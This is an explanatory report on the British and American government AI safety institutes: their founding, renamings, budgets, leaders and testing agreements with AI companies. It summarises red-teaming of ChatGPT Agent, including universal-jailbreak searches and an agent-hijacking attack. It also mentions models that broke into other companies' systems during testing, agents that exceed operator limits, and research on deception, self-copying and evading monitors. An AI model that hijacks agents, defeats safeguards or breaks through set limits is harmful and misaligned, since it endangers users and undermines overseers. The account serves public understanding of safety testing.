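# Public-private research cooperation on AI safety and the UK and US AI safety institutes

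## What is a government AI safety institute, and why do companies work with it?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten more countries with similar bodies, including France and Japan. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and both names are abbreviated AISI. The US AI Safety Institute, a centre in the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.

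Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the British, American and Japanese institutes. All three were technical government bodies with a remit limited to the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model, and the American centre also relies on voluntary agreements, so the big developers could refuse. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have all signed up with the British institute, the American one or both. Their reasons relate to what companies and governments each know about AI, but a few terms need explaining first.

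### Models, evaluations and safeguards

The institutes concentrate on frontier models. In the Bletchley Declaration, a statement from the British-hosted summit of November 2023, governments applied the word "frontier" to general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. The definition therefore moves with the technology, and a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one by 2026. "General-purpose" matters as much as "advanced". *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contrasts general-purpose models with conventional tools, which perform one specific task. People who test a frontier model have to think of uses that its developer may never have considered.

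An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for AISI's early evaluations: abilities that would help someone commit a cybercrime or build a weapon; effects on society, such as bias and manipulation; the strength of safeguards; and abilities that might cause people to lose control of a system, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

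DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISSI, is a fairly simple example. Its 600 questions cover procedures that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. The developers wanted to measure "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, reported that Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Even when a model classed a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered anyway. These two results concern ability and safeguards, respectively, but they don't establish how far a novice would get in a real laboratory, which is much harder to measure.

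Developers use safeguards to try to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. These include training that teaches the model to decline, filters that scan questions and answers, and monitoring that leads to bans for suspicious accounts. Testers often want to see a model without safeguards so they can learn what it is capable of. They also test it with safeguards to learn how hard an outsider would have to work to get at those capabilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American centre, said in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

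Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the public can use a model. If the testers find a fault before release, the developer loses some time, but if they find it afterwards, somebody may already have exploited it. With an open-weight model, a repair also won't reach every copy, because anyone can download the trained parameters. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

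### How an institute differs from a regulator

An AI safety institute measures, researches and advises, while a regulator applies rules, inspects companies and penalises those that break the rules. The British government said in 2023 that AISI was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release one. If AISI finds that a new model gives dangerous help to would-be attackers, it can tell the developer and ministers, but it cannot stop the launch. The Commons committee warned in 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action where public and company assessments of safety differ.

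The American centre writes standards of a sort, but they are best practices, which a company can ignore without breaking any rule. In November 2026 it asked for public comment on a draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The EU's AI Office evaluates general-purpose models much as the institutes do, but it also regulates the whole European AI market, as Araujo and colleagues point out.

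On 10 November 2026 Australia's government announced a new regulator for frontier AI companies, with the country's AI Safety Institute to supply the technical expertise. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly, according to the law firm Piper Alderman in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised "significant penalties" for companies that do wrong, as Mayger (2026) reported in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*. No draft legislation accompanied the announcement. Eight days later the Commons committee proposed a similar division of work for Britain. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would provide evidence, and a separate regulator could pause risky training or prohibit a release, according to the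 Society for Computers & Law in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

The Tony Blair Institute, in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, argued that giving AISI statutory powers would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body, presumably because a company will show its weak points more readily to a tester that cannot fine it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 critique, *Safety first?*, held that the voluntary approach was failing to provide proper assurance and called for statutory powers to replace it. The two positions are partly compatible, because a law could require companies to open their models to AISI and leave the penalties to another body.

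### Who knows what

A developer has the model, the internal data, the design of the safeguards and most of the people who understand how these fit together. In 2023 the British government observed that the leading companies carried out most evaluations of the most advanced systems in-house, without a common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results. It promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that developers would no longer be "marking their own homework". Three years later, MPs still found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

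Governments have secret knowledge of threats. A model's answer about weapon design may paraphrase an encyclopaedia or may help someone build a weapon, and it is difficult to tell which without knowing what states keep classified. For this reason, the British government argued that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security. Microsoft publicly agrees. It tests its own systems, but Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* credits AISI, CAISI and the agencies around them with expertise "uniquely held" by such institutions. CAISI's agreements therefore allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across the US government can take part.

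Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, although the government partner was the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), not an AI safety institute. Anthropic worked with the NNSA on a classifier, an automatic filter meant to pick out conversations that suggest nuclear misuse. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* attributes the subject knowledge to the government and the technical capability to industry, and it is hard to see how either partner could have built the classifier alone. Anthropic has since used it on conversations with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes the early results as good, though this is the company's own assessment.

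Academics and non-profit organisations are independent of both companies and the state, and they develop their own testing methods, but they have little access to companies' systems. Witnesses told the Commons committee that independent evaluators are not guaranteed access. The AI Security Institute (AISI) fills part of this gap by offering more than £15 million in research grants and publishing evaluation software, such as its Inspect tool, for others to use. The British government also saw a role for AISI as a go-between. Competition law and trade secrecy limit what rival developers can tell one another, but all of them can talk to a government institute.

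Even if companies and institutes pool their knowledge, there may not be enough of it. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) describes a "verification asymmetry" in which the abilities of AI systems are growing rapidly but the capacity to check them is not. Taylor, who established the American centre and now heads the AI company Axiomatic AI, wants public, standardised testing tools, which would make checking less dependent on private arrangements.

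### What each side gains and risks

Companies work with the institutes to gain credibility and expertise that they lack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that outside experts notice problems the company's own staff might miss, and that their involvement builds trust. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) likewise stresses what governments know about national security. Such posts are also publicity, which rather supports the view that companies want credibility. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, expects federal testing to help get the most capable models to government, allies and the defenders of critical infrastructure. He presents this as a matter of security, but these groups are also customers, so companies have a commercial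 reason to cooperate too.

Working with an institute also carries risks of delay and leaks. A test with no fixed timetable can hold up a launch while competitors carry on. Thorough testing can involve sharing a model without its safeguards or the design of its filters, which would be valuable to a thief. The US government has itself raised concerns about the security of shared models. In September 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

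Governments mainly gain early warning. AISI's founding mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, and AI minister Kanishka Narayan later spoke of understanding systems "as they evolve, not after the fact" in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Drawing on conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs around the start of December 2026 that AI development might soon involve little or no human work. 10 Downing Street announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that he had asked AISI to publish its briefing letter to him.

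The corresponding risk is that the institutes depend on the companies they test. In September 2026 AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, although AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By October AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan was confident that this would continue but told reporters that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" must be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome is. Dependence could also bias the testing, because an institute that needs access to a company's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Araujo and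 colleagues note that analysts worry that closeness to industry, though productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality.

Both sides say they want predictability, which can mean either knowing what models will be able to do before they can do it or knowing what to expect from government. Lehane asks for the second when he calls for consistent, repeatable testing in place of an undefined federal process and a patchwork of state laws. The two goals can conflict, because a test that uncovers an unexpected ability improves foresight about models but may disrupt a company's launch schedule.

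### One product, two governments

Both institutes examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, in 2025. The account of this work comes from OpenAI, though in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute welcomed its publication.

In May, two months before the release, AISI's testers began to attack the safeguards meant to stop the product from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave them access to unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal monitoring models. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that they could continue testing. The testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", ways of prompting that defeat the safeguards whatever the question, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports.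 OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and returned the strengthened version for them to test again. The teams met about once a week.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July. CAISI's staff, who had received early access and knew how the system worked, then attacked the released product and found two security flaws. The flaws looked useless to an attacker at first, but after further analysis the team combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computers that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

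AISI continued its rounds of testing through the release of GPT-5 in August. Its testers had advantages that no real attacker would have, and some of the failures they found would have been much harder for an outsider to find. Towards the end, even AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they set off so many of OpenAI's alarms that an ordinary user trying the same thing would probably have lost their account before finding one.

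## How were the UK and US institutes set up, and how have they changed?

The US and UK governments launched their AI safety institutes on 1 and 2 November 2023. Britain converted a taskforce that already had researchers, money and the prime minister's backing. The United States added a unit to a long-established standards agency, under an executive order that the next president could cancel.

### The British taskforce and the Bletchley summit

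Rishi Sunak's government announced the taskforce in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, with initial funding of £100 million. It focused on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, became its chair in June. The civil service employed hardly anyone who had built or tested such a model, so he first had to hire people who had.

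The taskforce hired quickly, according to its progress reports, which are still on the AI Security Institute's website. By 7 September, eleven weeks in, Hogarth's team had recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge and an advisory board of national security and machine learning experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. By the end of October it had tripled its research capacity, hired senior people from OpenAI and from Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and helped establish the country's fastest supercomputer.

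The summit followed on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. Political leaders and the heads of the main AI companies agreed there that the risks of advanced AI were significant and that testing was important. Sunak used the summit to turn the temporary taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, still chaired by Hogarth. The timing helped the new institute, which could not order anyone to hand over a model, because the companies had just publicly accepted that somebody should test what they built.

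AISI had started pre-deployment testing by February 2024, three months after its launch, and had brought in 23 more researchers since October. In May it had over 30 technical staff and announced a San Francisco office, where it could recruit and work closely with its American counterpart. Two years later it had more than 100 technical staff.

Many of the senior people came from the companies whose models AISI tests. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The other main source of recruits was the security services. Adam Beaumont, who was interim director in June 2026, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A civil service salary presumably cannot match what an AI company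 pays, so AISI, which describes itself as a startup inside government, emphasises other benefits to recruits, such as early access to unreleased models and priority use of a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025. The government wanted it to concentrate on serious security risks, such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to develop weapons. It also gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

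Excluding bias changed the remit, because the founding priorities of 2023 had included effects on society, with bias as an example. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute gave seven examples of its research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. An AI system that treats job applicants unfairly would not obviously fall under any of them. Manipulation, the other social effect the government singled out in 2023, remains under "human influence", which covers the use of AI to sway people's views.

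The change left intact the most speculative part of AISI's old agenda, its work on loss of control, which people in the field would normally call a safety problem. This work covers alignment (how reliably AI systems behave as their makers intend), control (how to oversee a system that may not behave as intended) and autonomy (including whether a model could copy itself or evade attempts to restrain it). In March 2025, a month after the renaming, AISI published its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control. By February 2026 its Alignment Project, which it funds with outside partners, had £27 million and was supporting 60 research projects. The new interest in crime was also visible, for example in a December 2025 plan to prevent people from using AI to create child sexual abuse material.

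### The move to the Cabinet Office

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, and descriptions written before then, including its own, still place it there. Andy Burnham abolished the department when he became prime minister on 20 July. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026), a fact sheet published two days later, confirms that responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services moved there too.

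Burnham also created an AI Taskforce, which has much the same name as the body Hogarth had led but a different job. It directs the government's overall AI strategy and has to find ways for AI to improve growth and public services. *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026), by the consultancy Verdantix, reports that the Taskforce has also taken charge of AISI and that its chair is Patrick Vallance, a former science minister who had earlier led the Vaccines Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's later announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), instead suggests that the two bodies work side by side, because Leung received one post at AISI and a separate one as security adviser to the Taskforce.

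The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister. It also left the testers in the same department as officials responsible for spreading the use of AI across the civil service, although DSIT had combined testing and promotion too. The stated reasons for the reorganisation (growth, devolution and better public services) had little to do with testing.

People close to the institute disliked the upheaval. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake", according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Losing staff would hurt AISI more than most public bodies, since its researchers can easily find work elsewhere. However, Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, the right to attend cabinet, which no previous AI minister had.

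The leadership changed in the same months. Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026. At the end of that month, Leung gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser for personal reasons, and became vice-chair. Hogarth has been chair throughout, under three prime ministers from two parties.

### An American institute inside a standards agency

President Joe Biden signed his executive order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence" on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required the companies that trained the most powerful models to report on their training and share the results of their safety tests with the government. It also required NIST to develop guidelines for testing AI. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to carry out much of this work.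 According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the institute was to assess risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring companies, universities and others together in a consortium.

NIST suited the US institute in some ways. It is responsible for American measurement, from the official time to the reference materials that laboratories use to check their instruments, and industry is used to its voluntary standards. But a small unit of a technical agency has little political weight, and this one existed because of a presidential order, which any later president can revoke.

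Like AISI, the American institute hired people who had worked in AI. Paul Christiano, its head of safety from 2024 to 2026, had worked at OpenAI and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and made ChatGPT possible. He still advises the institute and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, in his first week back in office. The institute survived, because the Commerce Department could keep a unit inside NIST without the order, but nobody knew how long it would last. In February, Fortune (2025) covered reports of staff cuts that NIST had not confirmed. Jason Green-Lowe, head of the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, warned that such cuts would save a trivial sum and leave the government unable to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. The institute also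 did not take part in that month's AI summit in Paris.

The administration first considered a new name that kept the contested word "safety". On 29 May 2025 Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the plan, citing two people who knew of it. One of them had seen a draft press release that left the institute's duties largely unchanged. Five days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. He complained that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the standards had always been voluntary.

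The tasks Lutnick listed for CAISI were less dramatic than his statement and similar to the US AI Safety Institute's earlier work. CAISI would help industry write voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. NIST (2025) told its advisers that the centre would be industry's primary point of contact in the government, and FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged its main role largely unchanged.

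The administration gave CAISI two new tasks. The first was to study foreign AI systems and look for hidden weaknesses in them, such as backdoors, which let an outsider secretly control a system. The second was to resist what the administration regarded as excessive regulation by foreign governments. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House extended the first task by telling CAISI to examine whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points, even though the administration had objected to a concern with speech at home.

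### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. It replaced him almost at once with Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Accounts of what happened to Burns differ slightly. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department changed its mind while he was still completing the formalities of joining, and quoted an official who thanked him for his willingness to serve. Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick that the administration had ousted Burns four days into the job.

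Khanna added that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The department did not give this reason, but the suspicion is understandable. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk to national security". If Burns's past employment did count against him, the centre has a wider problem, because most of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for the few companies that make them.

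Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary. This is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, which presented him simply as the next director, who would ensure that America led the world in evaluating frontier models. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become director of NIST only three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It still had not done so in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

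CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October, citing the news site The Information, that around April Lutnick had invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly. It also described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In October Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which had 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI.

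### "Super Intelligence"

The force took its name from an order that Trump had signed on 29 September 2026, titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" (Indian Defense News, *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand*, 2026). Trump told the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law allowed. He also told federal bodies not to acknowledge the old terms (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The official reason was that the technology now does "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" (order quoted in Yadav, *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*).

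Agencies complied quickly. NIST's main web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), was last edited on 30 September 2026, the day after the order was signed. By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order almost certainly explains the change, although the Commerce Department does not seem to have given a separate reason for it. Replacing "AI" with "SI" in the old name would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation. The name chosen instead adds one S to the old abbreviation.

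CAISSI tests the same kinds of model as before, but its new name could easily mislead readers because researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly everything. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order temporarily gave "Super Intelligence" the meaning that federal law already gives to artificial intelligence, and asked officials to work out a possible new definition within 60 days. CAISSI also stayed within NIST, which still presented the centre as its own when it invited comments on the draft testing guidance of 24 November.

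### The two institutes side by side

By late 2026 the two bodies had the following shape.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Cabinet Office since July 2026, previously DSIT | NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department |
| Legal basis | Decision of ministers, without legislation | Decision of the Commerce Department; Trump revoked the founding order in January 2025 |
| Budget | £66 million a year | $10 million a year |
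| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in June 2026 | "Tiny", with recent departures, according to the Associated Press |
| Stated mission | To give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI | To evaluate and enhance American AI innovation while keeping it secure |
| Leadership | Henry de Zoete (director), Ian Hogarth (chair), Jade Leung (vice-chair) | Arvind Raman (acting director, also director of NIST) |

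The Associated Press puts the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. This ratio exaggerates the difference between the two governments, because the US has a great deal of relevant expertise elsewhere, such as in the Energy Department and in the National Security Agency, which has a Super Intelligence Security Center. CAISSI can call on these agencies, and other American budgets may cover some of the testing that AISI has to pay for itself. Even so, $10 million is very little for the body that developers are supposed to approach first. OpenAI, whose models the centre would test, has asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

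### Why Britain built the larger institute

Britain spends more on its institute than the United States does, even though it has few frontier developers and the United States has most of them. The best explanation is that Britain needs its institute more. Nearly all the leading companies are American or Chinese, and even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to an American group. The US government has several ways to find out what a new American model can do, because it buys from the companies, has legal authority over them and runs intelligence agencies that some of them supply. The British government has far less to bargain with. An institute whose findings the companies value gives them a reason to show Britain models that they could otherwise withhold.

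In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) point out that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026, so that it could find vulnerabilities before anyone built the models into infrastructure Britain relies on. They also credit AISI with helping to shape how other countries understand the state of the science, by bringing together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with an advisory panel nominated by over thirty governments.

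Their economic argument is weaker. They write that an AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems for customers and employs more than 12,500 people, has "spun up around AISI". An institute of AISI's size can hardly have created all those jobs, and many of the firms must do ordinary commercial checks unrelated to frontier models.

Cavanaugh and Singer published their argument about access in July, but by September AISI did not have access to the newer Mythos 5.1. Technical skill makes a foreign institute useful to a company, but it does not stop the company's own government from restricting the institute's access.

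Domestic politics also helped AISI to grow. A Conservative government founded it, and the Labour governments that followed kept and funded it. Hogarth's long tenure is one sign that the parties have disagreed little about it. The American institute began as part of a programme that Trump had promised to undo, so in early 2025 it was unclear whether the institute would continue.

### Retreat from safety, or a narrower job?

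Both countries removed "Safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other in 2025, and many people saw this as a retreat. In the American case they could cite Lutnick, who presented the new name as the end of a period of censorship and regulation. Investing News Network described a "sharp ideological divergence" from the earlier institute. Britain also left bias, a harm that AI systems already cause, out of its institute's work, while continuing work on dangers that may never occur. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, raised a related objection to American policy in autumn 2026, telling the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter justifies secrecy and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

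The more favourable reading is that both governments narrowed their institutes' work to what a state institute does best. Universities, journalists and ordinary regulators can test a public model for discrimination and interpret the results without secret information. Few of them have the secret knowledge or the access to judge its advice on nerve agents. An institute with about 100 researchers cannot cover everything, so it makes sense to give it the questions that others cannot answer.

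The British evidence better supports this second reading. AISI continued its work on loss of control, put more money into alignment after the renaming than before, and kept growing. Dropping its work on bias is a real loss, and the argument about what others can study justifies it only if some other body has the money and access to take that work on.

The American record is harder to interpret, partly because the centre kept doing safety work after "safety" was dropped from its name. Christiano stayed as head of safety, and CAISI continued to test models for dangerous abilities. In October 2026, renamed again as CAISSI, it published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They deal with the "SI control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and breaks through the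 limits its operator has set. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes advice to restrict what agents can reach, prepare ways of shutting them down, and report incidents and near misses to CAISSI.

However, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House in June about reports that officials had ordered the centre to stop publishing its evaluations (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). Khanna, a Democrat, raised the same concern in August. The centre has also lost two directors in a year and has a fraction of AISI's funding. The 2025 name change did not cause these problems, and restoring the word "Safety" would not solve them.

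## What do the agreements between institutes and AI companies provide?

Under these agreements, developers let government scientists examine models before and after release, and the scientists tell the developers what they find. The two sides also do some research together. Both governments have announced the agreements mainly in short press notices, so most of the public detail about how they work comes from companies and testers who described their collaborations afterwards.

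### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute reached its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both were memoranda of understanding and not legally binding, as Jackson explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). The institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The parties would also research how to evaluate models and reduce the risks they pose. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

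The Trump administration later renegotiated both agreements. NIST disclosed this in May 2026 and said the terms now reflected the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions to CAISI. Its 2024 announcement had emphasised safety research and ways to mitigate risk, while the 2026 one emphasised national security and "the state of international AI competition". NIST did not specify which terms had changed, and neither announcement gives enough detail to tell whether the testers gained or lost any rights.

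On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings, and to conduct "targeted research". Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. NIST said the terms are flexible so that CAISI can respond to rapid advances in AI.

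In the same announcement, NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. CAISI had finished them by the day it announced the new agreements, so most of them probably depended little on those agreements. NIST also counted tests from before and after release together. The total therefore indicates how much testing CAISI did, but not how often it had access to a model early enough to influence the release.

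Microsoft's description of its US agreement is mostly about methods. The company and NIST will work on "adversarial assessments", in which testers try to provoke unexpected behaviour or misuse, and will build shared datasets and procedures so that others can reproduce the results. Microsoft also contributes research on detecting tampered models. It confirms that the work includes testing its frontier models, but does not give a timetable or specify which versions it will share.

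### The British arrangements

The British arrangements are more varied. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* has one section on technical information, in which the two sides promise to collaborate on understanding and mitigating security risks. It lists practical steps only as things this collaboration "may include", such as a new programme for sharing technical information and joint work on safeguards. The memorandum is not legally binding, but it does not affect any binding agreements. Such agreements may well exist, since a company would normally want an enforceable confidentiality contract before showing outsiders an unreleased model.

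Anthropic's cooperation with both institutes gradually grew from consultations into an ongoing partnership, in which Anthropic gave the testers access to its systems at various stages of development. UK AISI said in September 2025 that this kind of work with Anthropic and OpenAI aims to help governments understand the risks of AI better and to help the leading developers make their systems more secure.

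AISI announced its partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day as the American agreements. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, which is only a few sentences long, describes research into how to evaluate high-risk capabilities, how well safeguards work, and how conversational AI systems interact with users "in sensitive contexts". It does not promise access to any model, although Microsoft lists collaborative testing of its models as part of its agreements with the two institutes. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, AISI also signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a partnership with ElevenLabs on voice AI in February 2026.

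### Which companies have signed

The table compares these agreements with the White House accord of September 2026, a separate document about companies' own controls. Its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will work for the companies, and none of these commitments gives CAISSI access to models.

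| Company | Announced US agreement | Announced UK arrangement | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | Memorandum with the government; testing with AISI | Yes |
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Testing with AISI | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Research memorandum, December 2025 | Yes, through Google |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Partnership, May 2026 | No |
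| xAI | May 2026 | None among AISI's posts | Yes, through SpaceX |
| Meta | None in NIST's two announcements | None among AISI's posts | Yes |
| Nvidia | None in NIST's two announcements | None among AISI's posts | Yes |

Meta is the most important company missing from both of NIST's announcements. In August 2026 it became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Amazon, which also trains large models, and all Chinese developers are missing too. A company may have an agreement that neither side has announced, so the table may be incomplete.

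### How much the testers can see

Agreements that promise "access" can differ greatly in value. With ordinary access, testers send a model questions and read its answers, as a customer would. If the model refuses, they cannot tell whether it is unable to answer or its safeguards blocked the answer. They can find out by testing a version without safeguards.

Testers need information from inside the company to judge its safeguards efficiently. For the 2025 work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI its internal policy guidance, from which the testers could presumably see how the company distinguished legitimate biology from dangerous help. Access to the monitoring models' reasoning let them find weak points more quickly. OpenAI also turned off individual protections so that AISI could examine the parts of the system separately.

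Some of the reports AISI made using this access led to changes in the product itself, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to further training of OpenAI's classifiers. AISI also found faults in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out without triggering the moderation system. These faults would have been hard to notice from the model's answers alone.

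Anthropic gave government testers similarly extensive access, including non-public configurations, internal security information, early versions of safeguards and data about its classifiers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. By July 2026, AISI was also attacking frontier AI companies' internal monitors to find weaknesses.

None of the announced terms entitles the institutes to this depth of access. Such access also takes considerable work by the developer's staff. OpenAI's engineers built special configurations for AISI and changed them as results came in. A company that assigned nobody to help the testers could give them much less and still keep to its agreement. Even OpenAI's generous list does not include the model's trained parameters, which would let an institute run the model on its own computers without the company.

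### Which version, and how early

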